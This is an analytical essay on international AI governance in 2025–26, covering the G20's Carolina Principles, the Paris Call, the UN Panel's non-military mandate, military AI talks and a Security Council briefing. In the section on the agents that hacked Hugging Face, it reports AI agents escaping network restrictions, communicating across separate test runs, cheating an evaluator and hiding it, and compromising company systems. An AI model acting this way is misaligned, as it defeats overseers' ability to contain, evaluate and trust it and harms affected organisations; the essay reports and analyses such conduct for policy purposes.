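#### Does a lead last?

Abiri cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If a rival catches up that fast, a country that abolishes a safety law gains a few months' advantage but permanently loses the law's protection.

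The figures are from early 2025, and a gap in test scores is a narrow measure of a lead. The United States has five times China's share of the computing power that the UN Panel counted, so its companies can run many more copies of a model even if the models are equally good. A short lead could also grow. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned in November 2026 that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). If it does, whoever is a few months ahead when that begins might stay ahead. This possibility weakens Abiri's claim about leads, but it hardly strengthens the case for skipping safety checks, because a self-improving system is the kind people would most need to check.

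#### Do rules slow innovation?

Abiri answers that good rules often help, because companies know what to expect and uncertainty about liability can paralyse them more than a clear duty would. Much of the supporting research concerns environmental law. One review that Abiri cites, by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology.

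This is the least convincing part of the argument, and the best reply to Abiri is that rules do cause delays. Carmakers plan their models years ahead and can build an emissions limit into the schedule, but AI developers replace a frontier model within months, so a test of several weeks takes up a noticeable part of its commercial life. Anthropic lost almost three weeks of sales to the June order. Delaying a good product can harm patients and students as well as shareholders.

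Abiri's claim is also about well-designed rules, and the EU's missing standards show that governments do not reliably produce those.

Some rules slow developers much more than others, though. A large developer can publish a safety framework, as SB 53 requires, without delaying anything. Approval before launch takes longer, and a secret approval process with no deadline is worse still because the company cannot plan around it. Delay is therefore a reason to choose rules carefully, and it counts most against improvised controls like those the United States used in 2026.

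#### Does racing make a country safer?

Abiri thinks deregulating AI would make countries less safe in the near, medium and long term. It would first make cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier, later remove safeguards against AI-assisted biological weapons, and eventually push countries to deploy systems they cannot control.

The Trump administration's behaviour supports at least the part about cyberattacks. The administration had promised minimal regulation but imposed one of the harshest restrictions of the year, apparently because it thought leaving a capable model alone was more dangerous than holding it back. Domino Theory attributes this change of approach in 2026 to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which people can use to exploit security flaws in software.

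Supporters of racing can still reply that domestic safety rules do not slow foreign rivals, and that a country with weaker AI may be unable to defend itself. This argument is strong against rules that delay all AI development, but much weaker against rules that prevent model theft or keep models from helping attackers, because those rules protect the lead that supporters want.

Since Abiri wrote, the EU has postponed some of its obligations, and Trump has ordered a legal campaign against state laws. But Illinois and Vietnam have adopted new laws, South Korea's has taken effect, and China has added labelling duties. Competition seems to delay and soften regulation more than it abolishes it, and even the European delay owed more to missing standards than to fear of China.

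### The G7 and the G20

Small groups are attractive mainly because countries in an AI race can slow down more safely by agreement, and only those countries need to agree.

The G7 has close contact with the leading Western companies but does not include China. At the Évian summit in June 2026, its leaders had a working lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. A month earlier, officials had updated the Hiroshima process's reporting framework. France also brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the discussions, which let them give their views without making them members.

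On 2 September 2026, G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, reached consensus on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Domino Theory reports that the United States and China, both G20 members, signed the principles, which it interprets as discouraging AI-specific laws.

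The principles are softly worded and not binding, and they do not mention AI by name. Ministers agreed to apply existing sector rules "where appropriate", to focus new regulation on "novel considerations" that current law cannot handle, and to consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption". AI agents that break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July, are surely a novel consideration, so a government that wants a law on frontier models could quote the principles in its favour. The EU and China both have AI-specific rules and could sign without repealing any of them.

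The United States seems to have got less than it wanted. A White House official said beforehand that it would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. The Star reported that the final document urged this, but the published principles contain no such line. They do ask members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", which suits both the United States, whose government rejects global rules, and China. Nine days after this consensus, the Chinese state portal China.com.cn ran an opinion piece, *“卡罗来纳原则”藏着美国利己盘算* (2026), accusing the United States of hiding selfish calculations in the principles.

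G20 leaders are due to consider the principles at their summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The American invitation list leaves out South Africa and adds Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). South Africa is a founding member, and German Chancellor Friedrich Merz called for the United States to invite it, as Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026) reports. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that all G20 nations had endorsed the principles, but that is hard to reconcile with the host's ability to change the membership, which no country has at the General Assembly.

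### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

On 9 November 2026 French President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and companies for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Accounts differ on who signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists nine of each, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. The declaration remains open to new signers (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, 2026), which may explain the three extra countries but not why Sakana AI is missing.

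The Paris Call is more specific than anything the Geneva Dialogue produced. The companies promised to build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Signers also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to share warnings about serious incidents. Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, even when it crosses a border.

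The French safety group CeSIA rightly complained that the text is too weak. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and signers set no common limit on the risk a model may pose. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, so Macron obtained promises from American companies whose government had refused to make any. A UN text cannot secure promises from companies, because only states adopt it.

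Burnham wants to go further, and hopes to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on four guardrails. First, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

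Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, points out that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which makes it a more promising place than the G7 for an agreement on frontier AI. But the G20 also works by consensus, which weakened UN texts, and although it has fewer members, they include the same two countries that matter most. It will be hard to win support for independent checks from an administration that came to Chapel Hill to argue against new oversight.

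Britain will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This also creates a risk at home, because if the talks fail, Britain will have spent a year with neither an agreement nor a law. A domestic law would have given British negotiators an example to cite, as the AI Act does for the EU.

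### Do small groups help the UN or drain it?

At first sight, the case that narrower forums draw attention away from global talks looks strong. The United States sent a White House adviser to Geneva, but it sent its commerce secretary and chief science adviser to Chapel Hill, where Elon Musk, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Sam Altman joined them. It also leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that works on supply chains for chips and AI. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, several participants feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would further divide AI governance into an American and a Chinese camp.

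However, Washington had rejected UN governance of AI a year before the Chapel Hill meeting, so the G20 can hardly have been the reason it turned away from the UN. Poorer countries lose more, because their few experts have to choose between meetings. So do countries outside the smaller groups, because the main decisions may be made before they can take part.

Whether a small group helps the UN depends on what it shares. The Paris Call could help the UN Panel, which has no right to demand data from companies. If signers do put their test results in a public repository, the Panel and every government can read them. The Carolina Principles offer nothing comparable. In the accompanying statement, the G20 ministers left room for "engagement in international discussions", but they did not mention the Panel or the Dialogue. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) does not mention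 either body, although it credits the Hiroshima process and a Security Council meeting with preparing the ground for it.

One participant in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe thought the UN's most plausible role was coordinating existing bodies rather than creating new frameworks. Smaller groups would then have to bring their work to the UN. Britain will soon have a chance to do so, because its AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami summit. If Burnham took the proposals to the New York Dialogue in May 2027, governments outside the G20 could comment before the standards were final. His office did not mention the UN when it announced the plan.

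## What "non-military" means in AI agreements

Russia's draft of November 2026 covered only non-military AI, as did the earlier General Assembly resolutions 78/265, which the United States led, and 79/325. Governments that disagree on most of AI governance have repeatedly agreed on this limit. But neither resolution defines "non-military", and people use the word to mean three different things.

### Exclusion, obligation or forum

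An AI agreement that excludes military uses from its scope does not prohibit them. Armies can go on using AI as before, subject to any other law that applies, such as the laws of war.

A peaceful-use obligation is a duty not to use something for military purposes. In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, governments agreed to use the continent only for peaceful purposes. They banned military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests there and gave one another the right to inspect research stations. Nuclear safeguards apply a similar idea to a technology. Inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

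A civilian forum is a meeting whose participants come from outside defence ministries and armed forces. The label does not restrict what their governments may build or what the participants discuss, so science ministers could discuss military drones. A peaceful-use obligation also does not require a civilian forum. The Antarctic Treaty, for example, lets soldiers and military aircraft support research.

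The UN's AI resolutions exclude the military domain from their scope but do not oblige states to use AI only for peaceful purposes. In resolution 79/325, the General Assembly declared that the resolution and the activities of the two new bodies, the Panel and the Dialogue, were "limited to the non-military domain". In the operative paragraphs, it set up the two bodies, fixed their schedules and asked for staff and donations, but did not ask governments to keep AI out of their armed forces.

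In a December 2024 resolution on military AI, the UN General Assembly noted that the text "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". This clause limits the resolution's scope without banning civilian AI. The matching clause in resolution 79/325 is best read the same way, as a limit on scope rather than a ban on military AI.

Participants in the Dialogue need not be civilians. The Assembly opened it to governments and "all relevant stakeholders", so a government could send a defence ministry official as long as the discussion stayed on civilian AI. Scientists who advise an army may also sit on the Panel, although members must disclose professional interests that might affect their independence.

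### How the clause changed in 2025

Negotiators took the phrase "in the non-military domain" from the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, where governments had used it in setting out what they would do. Costa Rica and Spain issued the first full draft of the resolution on 19 March 2025, and delegations had gone through it five times by 12 May, according to the timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The non-military limit then became stricter over the last three versions.

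| Version | Wording | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|
| Revision 2 (in circulation by mid-June) | Recalls the Compact's actions "to be undertaken in the non-military domain" | The Compact |
| Revision 3 (24 June) | "focuses on artificial intelligence in the non-military domain" | The resolution |
| Revision 4 (17 July) | "limited to the non-military domain" | The resolution and the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue |
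| Final text (26 August) | As in revision 4, with small edits | The same |

Revision 2 of the UN General Assembly draft used "non-military" only to describe the Compact. It set no explicit limit on the Panel's task of assessing the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. A member who wanted to write about AI in military targeting could have argued that the mandate allowed it, and an opponent could have replied that a body created under the Compact is bound by the Compact's limits.

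Observers disagreed about when the restriction began. The human-rights organisation Global Partners Digital complained on 17 June, in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), that revision 2 already confined both bodies to non-military applications. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* lists the limit among the additions in revision 3. The wording supports Digital Watch, though Global Partners Digital correctly anticipated the direction of the talks.

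Revision 3 of the UN General Assembly draft applied the limit only to the resolution itself. It combined a soft phrase, "focuses on", with a firmer statement that the resolution "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. Neither phrase covered what the Panel might publish later, so the resolution could still have created a panel that studied military AI.

Revision 4 of the UN General Assembly draft closed this gap by naming the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue and replacing "focuses on" with "limited to". This was the change that mattered to the scientists, but CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* identifies a different paragraph, on how governments would follow up the Dialogue, as the main substantive change.

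In a letter accompanying revision 4, the Costa Rican and Spanish ambassadors put the draft under a "silence procedure", meaning it would stand unless a delegation objected by one o'clock the next afternoon (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025). At least one delegation evidently did object, because the final text has a different paragraph on follow-up and restores a limit of two Panel members per nationality. The non-military clause hardly changed.

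Neither Global Partners Digital nor Digital Watch names a government that asked for the tighter wording. Several governments had a motive, including those with the most advanced military AI, but that does not show that any of them asked for it. India defended the limit when the Panel's co-chairs briefed the Assembly in June 2026, calling for "strict adherence" to the mandate and scope that governments had agreed, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

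The non-military clause is in the preamble, after the words "bearing in mind", and the paragraph that gives the Panel its tasks has no such limit. A determined lawyer could argue that the Panel's work is therefore not restricted to non-military AI. The Panel hasn't tried this argument, probably because it depends on the Assembly for its survival and has little to gain from antagonizing it.

### The clauses compared

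Resolution 78/265 limits its definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems to those in the non-military domain. Its call to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law therefore presumably does not cover weapons.

The EU AI Act has a more detailed exclusion. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems that someone markets or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of the type of entity involved. A private contractor working only for an army therefore gets the same exemption as the army. The important word is "exclusively", and the Act's preamble explains how it works in three situations:

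- If the police start using a system that a company built for the army, the system must comply with the Act.
- If a company sells one system for both military and civilian purposes, it must comply as well.
- If an army adopts a system from the civilian market, the army's own use stays outside the Act.

EU legislators gave two main reasons for the exclusion. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and legislators thought international law a more suitable framework for military AI.

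Article 3 of the Council of Europe's convention treats defence and national security differently. It excludes matters of national defence altogether, because the organisation's founding statute of 1949 keeps national defence out of its work. A party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to national security activities, but it may choose to. A party that opts out must still act consistently with international human rights law and respect its own democratic institutions.

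#### Military, defence and national security

The terms "military", "defence" and "national security" are progressively broader. "Military" refers to armed forces and what they do. "Defence" also covers the ministry behind them, its research and its suppliers, and might include software that schedules appointments at an army hospital. "National security" is the broadest and vaguest term. It covers spying, counter-terrorism and the protection of power grids, and civilian agencies do much of this work.

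| Text | Military uses | Other defence work | National security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolutions 78/265 and 79/325 | Outside | Unclear | Inside, unless the use is also military |
| EU AI Act | Outside, if that is the only purpose | Outside, if that is the only purpose | Outside, if that is the only purpose |
| Council of Europe convention | Outside | Outside | Each party may leave it out |

Suppose a domestic intelligence service runs face recognition in a railway station solely to look for foreign spies. The UN Panel may study this, since no army is involved. The AI Act does not apply, because the system is used exclusively for national security. A party to the Council of Europe's convention may decide for itself whether the treaty applies, but keeps its human rights obligations either way. If the service shares the system with police looking for pickpockets, its purpose is no longer exclusively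 national security, and the AI Act applies.

The non-binding UN texts thus have the narrowest exclusion, and binding texts exclude more. This is to be expected, since a government loses little by letting scientists write about its intelligence services but could lose a great deal if an EU regulator asked for those services' files.

The EU's separation of civilian from military AI has also weakened outside the AI Act. Bruun and colleagues report that a European Commission strategy published in October 2025 named defence as one of eleven sectors for faster AI adoption, including for command and control. They call this a departure from the EU's traditional approach. The Commission now promotes military AI through its industrial policy, although the AI Act has no rules for it.

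### Three hard cases

#### A commercial model in a targeting system

Klare reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026. Using AI to help choose airstrike targets is military under any definition. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025 for its command in Belgium. Although the command is on EU territory, the AI Act would not cover using Maven for targeting there.

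The models inside such systems are harder to classify as military or non-military. Suppose a targeting system runs on a language model that the developer also sells to banks and hospitals. If the developer offers the model in the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply, including safety testing if the model poses systemic risk. Article 2(3) does not exempt the model, because it also has non-military purposes. The army would benefit from any such testing without being subject to the Act.

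But civilian testing would not measure how the model performs when a tired analyst has seconds to confirm a target. A version that the developer adapted only for the army, perhaps with some safeguards removed, would fall outside the Act. Similarly, the UN Panel could report how often a model misreads satellite images of crops, but not how often the same model mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher.

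#### A model that finds software flaws

A hospital's technicians can ask a model to look for weaknesses in a widely used program so that they can repair them, and a military cyber unit can give it the same instruction, perhaps to exploit them. The model does the same work in both cases, and people may not decide the purpose of the search until they have the results.

Defining "military" by who runs the model does not solve the problem, because the same operation would then be military in the United States and civilian in Britain. The US National Security Agency, which collects foreign intelligence and breaks into foreign networks, is part of the Defense Department. Its British counterpart, GCHQ, answers to the foreign secretary.

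In practice, governments and regulators have worked around the problem by focusing on private misuse. At the Panel's June briefing, the EU asked for short reports on cybersecurity and on malicious use by "non-state actors", a term that covers criminals but not governments. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers of the most capable models are also expected to assess whether those models could help with cyberattacks, whoever the attacker is. This approach is sensible because developers can measure a model's capabilities long before they can know who will use it.

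#### The agents that hacked Hugging Face

The best test of the line so far is the escape of OpenAI's agents, which culminated in July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions and communicated between test runs that should have been separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel drew on disclosures by both companies and on an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

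No army took part, so the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was well within its non-military mandate. If a state had done the same thing to a foreign company, however, diplomats would have discussed it as a cyberattack. In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel suggested that keeping AI safe might now be a question of "collective security", and no longer only of how companies are run. The Security Council, which is responsible for collective security, took up the risks of frontier AI two days later.

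According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued at that meeting that AI gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical knowledge with peaceful or harmful uses, which would bring the technology within the Council's remit. That day, the Australian prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into official health statistics. Evidence from a strictly civilian body had become relevant to a security debate almost at once, without anyone breaching the exclusion.

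Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel's reading of the case treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected ordinary company liability. The framing affects which institutions seem responsible. If the case is mainly about negligence, a court or regulator can deal with it, and there is little reason to involve the Security Council.

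The Panel did acknowledge the simpler explanation in its press release, calling the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", but it described the possibility that training gives agents goals of their own as the graver concern. Tucker and colleagues are right about the Panel's emphasis. But the two explanations are compatible, since a company can be negligent in containing a system that also behaves in ways the company did not intend.

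The exclusion of military AI would matter much more if the next escape began in a military laboratory. Even if the agents were similar and the damage to a civilian company was the same, the Panel would have trouble explaining the cause without discussing AI for military purposes. The Panel observed in its brief that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, and leaving out military incidents makes that problem worse.

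### What the exclusion gained and what it cost

The main argument for leaving out military AI is that it made agreement possible. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against the Assembly's text on military AI in December 2025. Any of them could have broken the consensus on resolution 79/325 if negotiators had included weapons in it.

A resolution that included military AI would probably still have passed, since 167 states supported the December text. The exclusion therefore did more to make the vote unanimous than to create the two bodies, and the unanimity lasted less than six months. Leaving out military uses may be necessary for consensus on AI at the UN, but it is not enough. The United States voted against the Panel's membership in February 2026 even though the Panel's scope excluded American weapons, and 57 states voted against Russia's draft, which covered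 only civilian AI.

The stronger argument for excluding military AI is that it kept civilian work moving. In the long-running talks on autonomous weapons, delegates were still debating in 2025 whether the word "lethal" belonged in the description of the weapons. If the Panel and the Dialogue had depended on settling such questions, neither would have met by now.

The Panel's timing is also good evidence that a non-military scope makes agreement easier. It began work in March 2026, while American and Israeli aircraft were bombing Iran, and its members included Americans, an Israeli and an Iranian. In June, co-chair Maria Ressa told the Assembly that the scientists had found it "remarkably easy" to reach consensus across national lines on most issues. Her fellow co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that any member could have recorded a disagreement at the end of the report, and none did. It seems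 very unlikely that the same forty people would have agreed in three months on a passage about how AI had chosen targets in Tehran.

Global Partners Digital warned that the exclusion could leave out many dual-use systems with serious consequences for human rights. So far this has happened less than the organization feared. The Panel has written about mass surveillance and about AI agents that can hack, both of which armed forces can use. It seems to treat a technology as civilian unless the use under discussion is military. This is a broad reading of its mandate, and probably the only workable one.

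The more serious problem with the exclusion is that the Panel cannot assess the uses of AI that could start or widen a war, which are among the uses governments have most reason to fear. The UN discusses military AI elsewhere, as supporters of the exclusion can point out, but those talks have no standing scientific body. Diplomats negotiating about AI in targeting therefore have less shared evidence than those negotiating about AI in schools.

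Splitting the subject into civilian and military AI also leaves the status of general-purpose models unclear. The civilian resolution of March 2024 and the military one of that December both cover the whole life of an AI system, beginning with "pre-design". At that stage a general-purpose model is neither civilian nor military, because its developer expects to sell it to any buyer. Either resolution could be read as covering the model or as leaving it to the other, and developers make many of the decisions that determine how dangerous it will be before a buyer's use settles which one applies.

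The Assembly could change the wording in its 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. Restoring "focuses on" would let the Panel examine how a fault in a civilian model affects its military uses, without turning the Panel into a disarmament body. Governments would have to decide whether that extra evidence is worth reopening a clause that almost no one contested in 2025. India's statement suggests that the change would meet opposition this time.

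## Where military uses of AI are negotiated instead

Separate diplomatic talks cover most of the military uses that the Panel and the Dialogue must exclude. These talks address military AI in general, AI in nuclear command, and autonomous weapons, and by December 2026 none had produced a binding rule. A year earlier, the General Assembly had passed a resolution on each subject. According to UN records, the United States and Russia voted against all three.

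| Resolution, December 2025 | Vote | United States and Russia | Britain and France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain (80/58) | 167-5-5 | Against | In favour | Almost certainly in favour |
| AI in nuclear command | 118-9-44 | Against | Against | Not against |
| Autonomous weapons (80/57) | 164-6-7 | Against | Not against | Abstained |

China is not listed as opposing or abstaining on resolution 80/58, so it probably voted for it. It could have skipped the vote, but its delegation abstained in a vote on autonomous weapons at the same meeting. For the nuclear resolution, the UN named only the opponents, so China may have supported the text, abstained or not voted.

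### Military AI in general

The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on military AI in 2024. It tasked Guterres with collecting governments' views on every military use except autonomous weapons, which already had their own talks. Bruun and colleagues report that only 31 member states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons. They take this as a sign that governments have better developed positions on autonomous weapons than on other military uses.

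Those that did reply expected AI to make armed forces faster and more precise, and some thought it could help protect civilians. They also feared that commanders would have less time to decide on targets, and that two sides might escalate a conflict by accident. Guterres recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" on the subject. In resolution 80/58, the Assembly approved a three-day meeting.

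The United States stayed away from that meeting, held in Geneva in June 2026, although one of the main examples discussed was the Maven targeting system, which its forces had used in Iran. According to Klare, participants considered measures ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus, and Russia rejected any binding measures. Most participants wanted to keep talking, and the South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that governments spend the following months working out what the Assembly should do next.

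The result was the third resolution, which the First Committee backed in October 2026 with 171 votes in favour, five more than the Arms Control Association recorded for the committee's 2025 vote. It added the "structured dialogue" that Nguyen reported, which brings the UN closer to the process Guterres wanted. Progress has been slow, however. In two years governments have moved from submitting their views to exchanging them, and then to agreeing on a more structured exchange.

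These newer talks cover military uses of AI that the older ones miss. Software that recommends targets for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon, even if the officer approves hundreds a day and rarely checks them. Armies already use such software in war, but governments have spent far less time negotiating about it than about fully autonomous weapons.

### AI in nuclear command

Mexico and several other countries proposed the resolution on nuclear weapons, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). The Arms Control Association says the main fear behind it, which former military officers share, is that AI in the systems that carry warnings and orders could give the people in charge false or corrupted data and lead them to launch weapons in haste.

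The opponents included every permanent member of the Security Council except China, even though the United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi agreed on the same point in 2024. Britain and France also co-sponsored resolution 80/58, so they were willing to discuss military AI at the UN.

The wording may explain the vote. The Assembly demanded human control over entire command, control and communications systems, which cover much more than the final decision to launch. A government could keep that decision for its president and still want AI to sort radar signals. The Assembly also described human control as a measure "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a goal that nuclear-armed states prefer not to be pressed on. The vote is therefore weak evidence that these governments want machines to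 make nuclear decisions, but it does show that they don't want the Assembly to set conditions on their nuclear forces.

### Autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons under the CCW are the oldest and most detailed. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision. Its expert group has met since 2017 and drafts from a "rolling text" that the chair keeps updating.

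The group agrees that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people must remain responsible for using them. Support has also grown, as Bruun and colleagues explain, for a two-tier system in which states would ban any autonomous weapon that nobody can use lawfully and set limits on the rest. States still disagree about which weapons belong in which tier.

Delegations also disagree about whether the laws of war already require human control. Most accept the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross think such control is already a legal duty, while the United States regards it as useful guidance. On the American view, a treaty requiring it would create a new duty rather than mainly spell out an existing one, and the American armed forces would give up a freedom they now have.

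In 2025, China sided with Israel, Russia and the United States on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons covered. Most other states wanted to delete it, because keeping it might exempt systems built to destroy vehicles or injure people from the rules.

#### The votes and the review conference of 2026

In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Support in the First Committee for resolutions on autonomous weapons also rose, from 156 states in 2025 to 163 in 2026, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

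Such majorities did not secure a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons at the CCW's review conference in Geneva that November. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

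Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 was weakened. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark wording that is not agreed. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain, and during the night it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" the instrument and that it would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

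Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his account relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. But JURIST likewise reports that the experts have two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, and that states will decide only at the end whether it should be binding.

The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", with some justification, because the previous mandate was only to formulate elements of an instrument and the new one is to produce the instrument. However, the parties must still agree by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding text in 2028 as they did in 2026.

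The majority could instead negotiate in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, or outside the UN, as governments did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The Assembly also allows broader discussion. The 96 states that took part in its consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025 could discuss police use and the spread of the weapons to armed groups, which the CCW tends to exclude because it focuses on the laws of war. Most of these states still preferred the CCW at that point, but they were waiting to see what it would produce.

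A treaty made elsewhere would probably be stronger but include fewer major military powers. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either the landmine or the cluster munitions treaty. Supporters of such a treaty argue that a clear ban can change the behaviour of states that never sign it. However, governments find it harder to give up a weapon when a hostile neighbour keeps it, and by late 2025 several members of the landmine treaty reportedly planned to withdraw.

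### Declarations outside the UN

Groups of states have also made voluntary promises about military AI. One is the US-led Political Declaration of 2023, which neither China nor Russia has endorsed. The Paris summit in February 2025 produced a separate declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons.

At the first REAIM summit on responsible military AI, held in The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. A similar number backed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, which Spain hosted in February 2026 after a five-month delay, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. The United States and China both declined.

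Support for these declarations has fallen while support for the UN resolutions has risen. This is probably because a vote for resolution 80/58 committed a government to little more than further talks, whereas the declarations concern how its armed forces should behave. The 35 signatures on a declaration about military conduct are therefore a better measure of what governments will accept than the 171 votes for a dialogue.

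### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France called a ministerial briefing on frontier AI during its presidency of the Security Council in September 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation, this was the first Council meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control. France had already joined Slovenia, Denmark and Greece in a statement on 31 December 2025 that promised to follow AI's implications for the Council's work. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, observed that the four countries avoided taking a position on AI governance because UN members disagree about whether the Council should have any role in it.

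All four speakers invited to the UN Security Council came from civilian science or business. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN Panel, warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control, and asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also called for licensing of frontier AI, although the Panel is not allowed to recommend policy, as Stanciuc reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

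Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share newly found vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

#### The French argument

France argued that the Council should be involved because AI could make dual-use expertise in the cyber, biological and chemical fields easier to obtain. More people could then carry out an attack large enough to threaten international peace, which the Council is responsible for maintaining.

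In 2004 the UN Security Council set a good precedent with resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors. A rule against using AI to help them get these weapons would extend the same idea, and Amodei's proposal comes close to such a rule.

France's argument has two weaknesses. First, universities and the internet also spread dual-use knowledge, and few people think the Council should regulate them, so France needs to show that AI adds much more danger than they do. Second, the argument fits misuse better than loss of control, which can happen without a terrorist. The escape of OpenAI's agents was stronger evidence for that risk.

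French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, urged states to write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese service.

#### The American and Chinese answers

Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, replied that fast progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, and repeated Washington's objection to global governance. His government does see danger in frontier AI, as its June order against Anthropic showed, but its position seems to be that the United States should handle that danger itself.

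Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for international cooperation and for giving development and security equal weight. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarises his position as support for shared global governance. This position was closer to France's than the United States' was, though general support for governance commits China to little, because it can veto any binding Council rule.

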